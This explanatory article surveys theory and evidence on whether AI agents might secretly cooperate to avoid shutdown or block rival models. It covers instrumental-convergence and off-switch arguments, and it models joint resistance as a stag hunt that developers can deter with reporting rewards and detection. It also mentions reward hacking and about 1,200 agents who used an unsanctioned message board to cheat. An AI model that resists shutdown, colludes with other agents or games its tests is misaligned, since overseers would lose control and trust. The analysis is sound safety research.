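# Could AI agents secretly work together to avoid being shut down?

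## What the claim says and what would have to be true

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps with little human help. Companies run them in large numbers, often as copies of one model working at the same time. Some people fear that such agents could secretly work together to keep themselves or one another from being switched off, or to stop developers from creating rival models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, mentions collusion between agents as a concern that some researchers had raised, and describes the evidence as limited. It drew on work published before December 2025, and researchers have published a good deal since.

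### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights little by little to improve the network's output, without anyone writing them by hand.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human text. Predicting the next sentence of a story well requires taking into account what each character knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a man who is asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself. According to the paper, pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, including real people and fictional AI systems, and later training refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users meet. Marks,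 Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, say they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even partly right, the way characters in human writing react to the threat of death could affect how an AI assistant reacts to the threat of shutdown.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For programming, the check may be whether the code passes a set of tests. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so the model can earn it without doing the task as intended, for instance by altering the tests instead of fixing the bug. This is called reward hacking.

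Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them to do this because it helps with hard problems. Researchers can read the chain of thought to investigate why a model acted as it did, although a decision may depend on things the model didn't write down.

A developer makes an agent by connecting the model to tools through additional software. If the job is to fix a bug in a program, the model writes a command to open a file, the software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. This loop repeats until the job is done or somebody stops it. What an agent could do about its own shutdown depends heavily on its tools. An agent with only a calculator can do nothing, while one that can run code on its operator's servers has at least some options.

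### Three kinds of shutdown

An instance is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances can run at once from the same set of weights, each with its own task and input text. No instance has access to another's work unless somebody has connected them.

The mildest kind of shutdown is ending an instance. This happens constantly, whenever a task finishes or an operator stops a process. A new instance can run on the same weights a moment later, but it will lack whatever the earlier one learned while running unless a record was saved.

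A developer can also withdraw a whole model from use, usually to save money. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves. In the same document, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but kept the model available to paying Claude users and, on request, through its API. Even a model that nobody can use could return to service as long as its weights remain in storage.

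Deleting every copy of a model's weights is the most drastic way to shut it down. Nobody could then start another instance, and training a replacement from scratch would not reproduce the same weights. The developer cannot do this for models whose weights anyone can download. An operator facing a dangerous model might still want deletion, because someone could steal stored weights and run them elsewhere.

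These are easy to confuse. "The model resisted shutdown" could describe an agent that kept a process running for ten more minutes to finish its work, or one that tried to save its weights from erasure. The remedies also differ. Anthropic lists shutdown-avoidant behavior among its reasons for rethinking how it retires models. A promise to keep the weights might well help if the model is trying to avoid deletion, but it would not help if an agent resists because its task is unfinished.

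### Whose survival is at stake?

When a thousand instances run on one set of weights, "keeping itself running" is ambiguous, because an operator can end 999 of them without affecting the weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a user is dealing with an instance, the weights or something else. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the user is dealing with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with the abstract model or a piece of running hardware. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes a wider debate in which the candidates include the model, the instance and the persona (the character the model enacts).

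*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five things that a model's "I" could refer to and gives a rule for when each one ends. For shutdown, it matters which of these an agent's behavior protects. The table applies the rules to two shutdowns in which other instances or a successor model stay in service.

| What "I" refers to | An operator ends one instance | A developer deletes all copies of the weights |
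|---|---|---|
| The weights | Continues | Ends |
| The running instance | Ends | Ends |
| The model family, including successors | Continues | Continues |
| The goal | Continues if another system pursues it | Continues if the successor pursues it |
| The preferences | Continue if another system has them | Continue if the successor has them |

An agent that protected only its own process would have reason to resist even a routine shutdown. One that protected a goal might accept being shut down if it could leave good notes for the instance that took over the project. The same agent might object strongly to a rival model with a different goal, even if nobody planned to shut anything down. So resisting shutdown and opposing rivals can come from different motives. Hao and Ho deliberately trained models to describe themselves in these ways. An ordinary model may have no settled view of itself,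 or its view may change with the wording of a prompt.

### Four conditions

For AI agents to secretly work together to avoid being shut down, four things would have to be true at once. The agents would need a motive to avoid being shut down. They would need a way to find and contact one another. They would have to be able to agree on a plan and carry it out together. And the people in charge would have to stay unaware until it was too late to step in.

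Other assessments divide the problem in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors behind any loss of human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, considered means, motive and opportunity to judge whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Both schemes apply to a lone agent as well as to a group. A claim about groups needs finer distinctions, since a highly capable agent can still have no way of learning that any other agent exists.

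An invented case shows that some of the four conditions can hold without the others. An insurance company runs forty copies of one model to check claims, and it plans to switch them all off on Friday evening.

Suppose one copy is halfway through a large claim, and its written plan is to keep working past Friday until it finishes. That copy has a motive to avoid being switched off, but it has no link to the other copies, and any manager can read its plan.

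Suppose instead that all forty agents share a folder of notes. They can now communicate with each other, but their work gives them no reason to care about Friday's shutdown, and they use the folder only to look up policy numbers.

Without the folder, the copies may still be able to act together. They have the same weights and instructions, so each one chooses to file urgent claims under the same heading. Their work fits together without any communication between them, and the managers can see all of it.

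Secrecy may require no skill. For example, a disk fills up, one copy's activity log fails to save, and for two days nobody knows that the copy was checking claims.

For the feared event to happen, the copies must have something to lose on Friday, find the folder, agree there to change the switch-off date, and keep the managers from noticing. Even then the plan could fail, because the copies might lack permission to change the date or somebody might cut the power. Real cases can meet only some of these conditions. Greenblatt (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to help one another cheat. The agents had to reach one another and act together, but they did not need a motive to survive.

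An agent may act to stay running for its own sake or because it cannot finish a task once it is off, and both count as self-preservation. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* distinguishes this from peer-preservation, in which one model protects another from shutdown. An agent can also delay its shutdown without any such motive, for example by misreading a stop order and continuing to work. An observer who saw only the delay could not tell whether the agent was trying to avoid shutdown.

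*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that collusion has no universal definition but generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. By that definition, agents that openly refused to run a shutdown command would not be colluding, though their managers would face much the same problem. It seems more useful to treat collusion as coordination against the people the agents are meant to serve, and to ask separately whether those people know about it. They may not know because the agents hid something, or merely because nobody looked.

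### Coordinating, or just doing the same thing

Copies of one model can all do the same thing at the same moment without having arranged it. A thousand instances with the same weights and nearly the same instructions may all refuse the same command, even if none of them knows the others exist, for the same reason that a thousand copies of a calculator give the same answer.

Tacit coordination, in which each party picks whatever it expects the others to pick, lies between that and an exchange of messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two players who cannot communicate. Each names a number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize only if the numbers match. Players choosing at random would win one time in a hundred. People do much better by choosing numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Such an obvious choice is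 called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

To measure agreement in a larger group, Aharon and colleagues use a coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random made the same choice. If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$, the index is

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With ten agents, of which seven choose 50 and three choose 1, this gives (42 + 6)/90, or about 0.53. A high value shows that the agents' choices coincide, but not whether any agent took the others into account. Testing that requires varying the instructions, as in the human experiments on which the team built. Some participants in those experiments picked an answer, others guessed what a partner would pick, and others tried to match the partner. If agents choose differently when they know that a match counts, they are adjusting to one another. If their choices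 don't change, a shared habit alone may explain the agreement.

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons an option may stand out to a copy of a model, which matters once agents can see traces of each other's work. The first is default salience, where the option stands out from the copy's prompt and weights alone, as the main station at noon might occur to two strangers who need to meet in a city. The second is precedent, where the option stands out because others have visibly chosen it already. In the paper's experiment, copies take a quiz and can write on a shared wiki that has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's answer only by typing the page's exact title. The first meeting therefore depends on default salience. After that, a page full of other copies' notes can draw in later readers, even though nobody addressed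 a message to them.

The difference matters because cutting the channels between agents would stop a plan that depends on messages, and would also remove precedent, but it wouldn't stop a thousand instances from each resisting shutdown independently. Only changing the model or its instructions would help with that.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show that an agent with certain goals would have reason to avoid shutdown, or that a group of such agents would gain by acting together, but experiments are needed to find out whether any existing model has such goals.

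Tests of a single model examine whether it has a motive to avoid shutdown and whether it resists. Researchers let an agent learn that it will be shut down, then vary its instructions to see what changes its behavior. Even if the model resists in every run, the test doesn't show whether it could find allies. Tests in which one model can save another come closer to the claim, but a rescue isn't necessarily joint action, because one agent can protect another without its help or knowledge. Group simulations can show joint action directly, but they are weaker evidence that agents could reach each other on their own, because the experimenters usually supply the communication channel and often the reason to use it.

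That objection does not apply to a real incident, since nobody set it up as a test of collusion. But a real incident happens only once, and outsiders may know little about the conditions. Tan and colleagues built their quiz game because researchers cannot rerun such incidents exactly. In training studies, researchers change the text or rewards that a model learns from and compare the results. This can show what produces a behavior in the models they trained, though it is somewhat uncertain whether larger commercial models acquired it in the same way.

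Current models regularly recognize that they are probably being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This evaluation awareness can also distort the results of any experiment with them. A model may behave better because it detects a test, or act out a dramatic escape because the scenario reads like a story that calls for one.

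## Theory: why an agent might avoid shutdown or keep rivals from existing

The classic argument that an AI system would have a motive to resist shutdown is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves unless their designers deliberately counteracted the tendency. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once somebody switches it off, so if it chooses whatever actions lead to the most good chess, it will avoid actions that let people switch it off. The argument doesn't require an AI system to have evolved a wish to survive, or anyone to have programmed one into it.

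### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent can have a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. If the agent has a final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake, and that goal concerns the future, then it can make success more likely by still being around to act. Bostrom calls survival a convergent instrumental value because it is useful for a wide range of final goals.

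Having a reason to survive is not yet the same as resisting shutdown. The agent must also recognize the reason, which Bostrom thinks is more likely the more intelligent it is, and resistance must be worth what it costs. Suppose that success is worth $V$ to the agent. Its chance of success is $p_{on}$ if it keeps running and $p_{off}$ if it doesn't, and resisting costs $c$. Then it gains by resisting only if

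$$V(p_{on} - p_{off}) > c$$

$p_{off}$ is zero for the chess robot, because only its own games count, but it is well above zero for many other goals, because somebody else can finish the work. Bostrom likewise notes that software agents that can copy themselves exactly may have little reason to preserve one particular copy.

Bostrom also objects to Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and struggles to control. Most adults file tax returns because not filing would interfere with their other plans, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive. If the argument is right, an agent could likewise resist shutdown without feeling any urge to do so.

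### The off-switch game

The chess robot is certain of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to benefit a person but is unsure what that person wants. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

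Suppose the robot estimates a 70 percent chance that the plan is worth 4 to the person and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −6. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The difference of 1.8 is the expected harm that the off switch prevents. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person would press it only to stop a bad plan, and stopping a bad plan serves the robot's goal too.

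More generally, let $U$ be the plan's value to the person and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the person lets a plan of that value go ahead. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this incentive is never negative when the person always chooses correctly. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan might be good and might be bad.

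But people make mistakes. The table extends the example to a person who makes the wrong choice in a fixed share of cases, and to a robot that is 98 percent sure its plan is good.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acts immediately | Waits, person never errs | Waits, person errs 10% of the time | Waits, person errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.34 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 3.80 | 3.92 | 3.52 | 2.30 |

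The less confident robot prefers to wait unless the person errs more than about 39 percent of the time. For the more confident robot, the limit is about 3 percent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot that is too certain what an irrational person wants still has less reason to defer. Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot will also bypass people when its confidence is mistaken.

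The result can also fail if the robot has another way to find out what the person wants. It might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Most importantly, the robot in the game wants only what is good for the person. But the chess robot gains nothing by waiting for a person's verdict, because a person's objection isn't evidence that the plan would lead to less chess.

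### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

Another approach is to design the agent's preferences so that it gains nothing by resisting shutdown. In 2015, Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem, which is how to change an agent so that it lets people switch it off but otherwise behaves as before. The obvious solution is to compensate the agent for being shut down. If finishing a job is worth 10 to the agent, its designers can make shutdown worth 10 as well. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result Soares's team found was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to keep the switch working. The two values must also match exactly. If the job turns out to be worth 11 and shutdown is still worth 10, the agent has a reason to resist, and if the job is worth only 9, it has a reason to get itself shut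 down.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a less fragile arrangement, in which the agent has preferences only between outcomes where shutdown comes at the same time. If shutdown comes at noon either way, the agent would rather have processed ten invoices than nine. But it has no preference between ten invoices with shutdown at noon and twenty with shutdown at six. This remains true if the twenty becomes twenty-one, whereas an agent that valued the two outcomes equally would then prefer the later shutdown. If resisting shutdown takes time away from the invoices, the agent would have processed fewer by whatever time shutdown came, so it has a reason not to resist. Developers would still have to train these preferences into a real agent and check that they hold in new situations.

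### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used a mathematical model to work out how many possible goals would favor staying on if nobody designed an agent's goals with shutdown in mind. Their model was a Markov decision process, a simplified world in which an agent chooses actions to move between a fixed set of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

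One example is an agent that can settle permanently in one of four states: shutdown, or room A, B or C. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If any reward function's rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many reassignments favor ending up somewhere other than shutdown as favor shutdown. In this sense, they say, "most" reward functions favor avoiding it. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most ways of scoring the game would make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the real score.

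The theorem has demanding assumptions. The world has finitely many states, and the agent can observe which one it is in and acts optimally. For the shutdown result, the agent must also care about the distant future as much as the present. An agent that cares only about the next moment may not tend to keep its options open. In one of the paper's examples, if rewards are equally random across states, the path with more options is no more likely to be best for such an agent than the path with fewer. The theorem also counts all reassignments of rewards equally, so it is little help in predicting which goals real systems have, since designers do not hand out rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that their results do not prove superintelligent agents will seek power.

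Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Many goals can fit the same training, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The paper concludes that power-seeking is "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible, but the settings it lists are all mathematical models and small grid worlds.

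### Does a random goal favor survival?

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if survival would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will probably try to survive. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one because it takes time and they might fail. An agent sent to fetch milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire extra resources or technology, since doing so would only delay it.

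Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two options, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more options, it is slightly more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance, which don't necessarily include survival. If the agent is highly disruptive, the future may be more predictable without it. Gallow does find that agents tend to preserve their desires and to prefer actions that allow more choices later, but argues that neither amounts to a general tendency to survive or gain power.

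Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so only one future is open to it. An agent that survives can still get that future by doing nothing, but it can also choose others. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose a larger set of options over a smaller one when the larger set includes everything in the smaller.

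Much of the disagreement is about whether surviving and doing nothing is the same outcome as being destroyed. Tarsney treats them as the same but admits this is an idealization. In Gallow's model, an agent can care about any difference between two outcomes, including which choice it made, so it might strongly prefer either one.

The odds also depend on whether shutdown is compared with one alternative or with several. In the four-state example, shutdown beats room A in half of the 24 arrangements, which matches Gallow's even odds for two options, but it beats all three rooms in only a quarter of them. Survival has the advantage when it allows many plans, any of which might turn out to be the best. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that leading to more plans counts in favor of an early action, but pointed out that those plans are also less predictable, which counts against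 it. Gallow had no idea which effect would be larger in the case they were discussing.

Sharadin (2024) rejects more of the argument, claiming in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that two accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal both undermine the frightening conclusions. Tarsney's defense is also limited, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent deciding whether to keep a process running for another hour is not in that position. The theory gives some reason to expect agents to value survival when everything else is equal, but very little idea of how much they would risk for it.

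### The argument about rivals

An agent with a goal may also have reason to stop other agents from existing. A rival could shut the agent down, or hinder it by using the same computers or undoing its work. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. Stopping a rival may be easiest before it exists. Since a withdrawn model can return to service, an agent worried about a rival would gain more from the rival's deletion than from its withdrawal.

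Whether an agent should prevent another agent from being created depends on what the other agent would do. Suppose an agent calculates pi on 100 computers, and its developer plans to create a second agent and give it half of them. Preventing this would take up 10 of the first agent's computers, leaving 90 to calculate pi.

If the second agent would search for prime numbers, letting it exist leaves the first agent only 50 computers for calculating pi, so the first does better by preventing it from existing. If the second agent would also calculate pi, all 100 computers would serve the first agent's goal, and interfering would waste 10. The first agent does equally well either way if the second would spend 80 percent of its effort on pi. A rival with a completely different goal could also be worth allowing if it were useful enough. For example, if it doubled the speed of every computer, the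 first agent's remaining 50 would do the work of 100.

By this reasoning, an agent would be hostile to rivals unless their goals overlapped or the rival was useful. It would have no reason to help another agent merely because both are AI systems. Even two copies with the same weights can be rivals, for example if each wants to win the same chess tournament. They can gain by protecting each other if both want the same outcome, such as accurate hospital records. If an agent rescued a peer that was useless or hostile to its goal, this reasoning would not explain it, so tests with hostile peers are particularly informative.

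The formal support for this argument is weaker than for the one about survival. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when rewards in the distant future matter, optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking harms other agents. Bostrom warns that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways researchers do not fully understand. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An agent that attacks a rival also risks losing, or alerting the people who could shut it down.

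Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent might have no reason to resist retraining that gave it a new goal, but still have reason to stop a rival from taking its computers today.

### Short-lived agents with narrow tasks

Much of this theory concerns hypothetical agents with great power or very long-term plans. Many real agents work on one task for a few hours and then stop. The inequality earlier in this section gives a rough idea of what to expect from these agents.

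Suppose an agent is converting a company's records to a new format. The finished job is worth 100 to it, and resisting shutdown would subtract 8, because resisting takes time and might annoy a manager into discarding the work. If the agent keeps running, it has a 95 percent chance of finishing. If it stops and nobody else knows where it left off, the chance that the job gets done falls to 20 percent. Resisting then gains it 75, which outweighs the loss of 8. But if it has left good notes and a new instance can take over, the chance is 90 percent. Resisting then gains only 5, so the agent does better to stop. Once the records are finished, it gains nothing by continuing to run.

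The theory therefore predicts that such an agent will sometimes delay a shutdown in the middle of a task, but less often when it can easily hand the task over, and not at all once the task is done. It also predicts that the agent will have little interest in distant rivals, since a model planned for next year cannot interfere with a task that ends this afternoon.

Even an agent with a limited goal can have a reason to keep running after it appears to have finished. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, then check its counting, and continue indefinitely if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. An agent that wanted to be certain its records were correct might have a similar reason to keep running. Training might also give an agent with a narrow assignment some broader aim, in which case finishing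 the assignment would not remove its reason to avoid shutdown.

Long projects can involve many short-lived agents, each doing a small part. If every agent cares about the whole project and any of them can be replaced, none has much reason to protect itself. But they would all have the same reason to object if someone decided to cancel the project.

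## Theory: when several agents would act together against a shutdown

Agents that share a reason to object to a shutdown may still do nothing. Each might expect the others to comply, and expect that if it resisted alone it would fail and draw the attention of the people in charge. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to calculate how confident an agent would have to be that others would join it before resisting made sense.

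### The resistance game

Suppose a company plans to switch off two agents, and they can prevent this only if both resist. If both resist, each gets 4. An agent that resists alone gets −6, perhaps because its developers discard its work and retrain it. An agent that complies gets 0. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the agents have a motive to keep running.

If an agent thinks the other will resist with probability $p$, resisting is worth $4p - 6(1-p)$ on average. This is more than 0 only if $p$ is above 0.6. So two agents will both comply if each thinks the other has a 50% chance of resisting, even though both would be better off resisting together.

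Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both agents resist and one where both comply, because in each case neither gains by changing only its own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a player with no idea what the other will do might treat both choices as equally likely. Resisting is then worth −1 on average, so the agent does better to comply. An agent willing to sacrifice itself for the other would count failing alone as a smaller loss, and would resist at lower odds of the other joining in.

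Developers can raise the probability $p$ of the other agent resisting that an agent needs before resisting is the better choice. Suppose they give a complying agent a reward of 2 for reporting one that resists. Complying is now worth $2p$ instead of 0, and resisting is better only if $p$ is above 0.75. Or suppose they offer no reward but have a 20 percent chance of catching both agents when they resist together, with each getting −6 if caught. Joint resistance is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 on average, and the threshold is again 0.75. If the developers do both, resisting is worth $8p - 6$ and complying is worth $2p$. Resisting is then never better, and it is equally good only if the agent is certain that the other will resist.

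The reward also makes it harder for the agents to trust each other's messages, because an agent can now earn 2 by persuading the other to resist and then reporting it. Without the reward, an agent that plans to comply gets 0 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by lying about its plans.

Trust matters less if one agent can watch the other move first. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that once one hunter has spent a day on the stag, the other does best to join in the next day, so the first can safely begin. Similarly, if one agent had visibly started to resist, the other would get 4 for joining and 0 for complying. A reward of 2 for reporting would not by itself change the second agent's best choice. Combined with the 20 percent chance of capture, it would make joining and reporting equally good, and a slightly larger reward would make reporting better. The first agent would also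 have to let the second see what it was doing without alerting the developers, who could otherwise stop it before the second acted.

### Larger groups

If a plan needs ten agents and fails unless all of them resist, each agent has to be confident that the other nine will. Suppose each of the nine will independently resist with 90 percent probability. The chance that all nine do is $0.9^9$, or about 39 percent, which is well below the 60 percent that an agent needs. To reach 60 percent, each of the nine would have to be about 94.5 percent likely to resist. In a group of 100, each of the other 99 would have to be about 99.5 percent likely to resist.

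A plan is much easier to carry out if it can survive some refusals. If any five of the ten agents are enough, an agent needs only four of the other nine to join it. If each of the nine has a 50 percent chance of resisting, the chance that at least four will is about 75 percent. But a plan that depends on secrecy usually can't survive refusals, because a single report can expose it.

Doubt can also spread through a group of good reasoners. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a game invented by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person presses, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays better on average only if each other player is at least 89 percent likely to hold back too. A player who thinks it obvious that nobody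 should press may still wonder whether someone else will waver, which is a reason to waver, and then realize that the others are probably having the same thought. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt, and suggests that a group of brilliant logicians might give in to it sooner than a group of amiable slow thinkers. If so, greater intelligence would not always make it easier for agents to resist shutdown together.

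### Cooperation that depends on the future

A large enough reward for reporting turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If an agent got 5 for reporting a resister, for example, it would do better to betray a resisting partner than to join it and get 4. Two agents that played only once would have no selfish reason to cooperate, but they might have one if they expected to meet again.

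Imagine two agents that review each other's work every day. Each can cover up the other's mistakes, which counts as cooperating, or report them. If both cover up, each gets 3, and if both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent covers up until the other reports it, and from then on reports every day. If $\delta$ is the probability that another day follows the present one, covering up every day is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ in total. Reporting today brings 5 now but only 1 on each later day, for a total of $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Covering up is at least as good when

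$$\delta \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

Covering up is worth more than reporting when another day is 80 percent likely (15 versus 9), but less when it is only 30 percent likely (about 4.3 versus 5.4).

People respond to such incentives. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared prisoner's dilemmas that continued at random with games of fixed length. The prospect of further rounds reduced opportunistic behavior, much as the theory predicts. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reviewed many such experiments and found that people were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium. But constant defection is always an equilibrium too, so a high chance of meeting again does not guarantee cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026)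 reports that language models also play differently depending on their company and generation.

Expecting a shutdown weakens this kind of cooperation. If the two agents know that they will both stop running for good on Friday evening, neither can punish the other for what it does on Friday, so both will report. Because both will report on Friday anyway, covering up on Thursday gains them nothing either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier day. By announcing a shutdown, developers may therefore undermine the cooperation that agents would need to resist it.

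The effect is probably weaker in practice than in the proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. Cooperating for a while can be worthwhile if there is even a small chance that the other player does not reason all the way back from the last round. The date is also less final if the agents believe they can cancel it. Backward induction removes only cooperation that relies on fear of later punishment. It does not undo joint resistance in the original game, where an agent that expects the other to resist does best to resist too, even if they will never meet again.

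Punishment also requires memory. An agent that starts each task with no record of earlier ones cannot punish another agent for what it did in those tasks, unless it finds notes that another instance left.

### Acting together without messages

Copies of one model might act together without messages or a shared history. Hofstadter's idea of superrationality is one argument for this. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each player's choice applied to their games with all 19 others. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

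Hofstadter reasoned that if the question has a logical answer, every rational player must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and it is better if everyone cooperates. Players are superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

Most of his friends disagreed. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for other reasons. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the problem, defected because he thought his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's.

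Nagel's objection applies even to perfect copies. If my copy and I always choose alike, my cooperating is good evidence that the copy cooperates, but it doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Whatever the copy does, I get more by defecting. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational player should consider what its choice is evidence for or only what its choice can cause. Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality and relied on particular examples.

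An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other agent's choice assesses the resistance game differently. The table compares such an agent, which expects the other to make the same choice as itself, with one that treats the two choices as independent.

| Developers' measures | Independent choices: resist if the other's chance of resisting is above | Linked choices: resist if the chance of a match is above |
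|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Reward of 2 for reporting | 75% | 67% |
| 20% chance of catching joint resistance | 75% | 75% |
| Both | Never | 80% |

Rewards for reporting deter the second agent much less, because if it complies, its copy will probably comply too, leaving nobody to report. The rewards would have no effect on two agents that were certain to choose alike. To deter them, the developers would have to make joint resistance worth less than complying, which would require catching it more than 40 percent of the time.

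Real copies are unlikely to match so perfectly. They may have different instructions and tasks, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Similar reasoning could also lead copies to comply together as well as to resist together. If training has made one copy inclined to comply, the others will probably comply too.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, described another way for players to cooperate in a single game, which does not depend on that philosophical dispute. Each player submits a computer program to act for it, and the programs can read one another before they act. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, both players get 3 if they both submit this program. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the first player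 gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to punish it. In the resistance game, these outcomes include both agents complying and both resisting, so the theorem doesn't help predict which they would do.

The identity test also fails if one program has an extra space, even if the two programs behave identically. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run each other instead of comparing text. Such programs treat two other programs alike if those two act alike.

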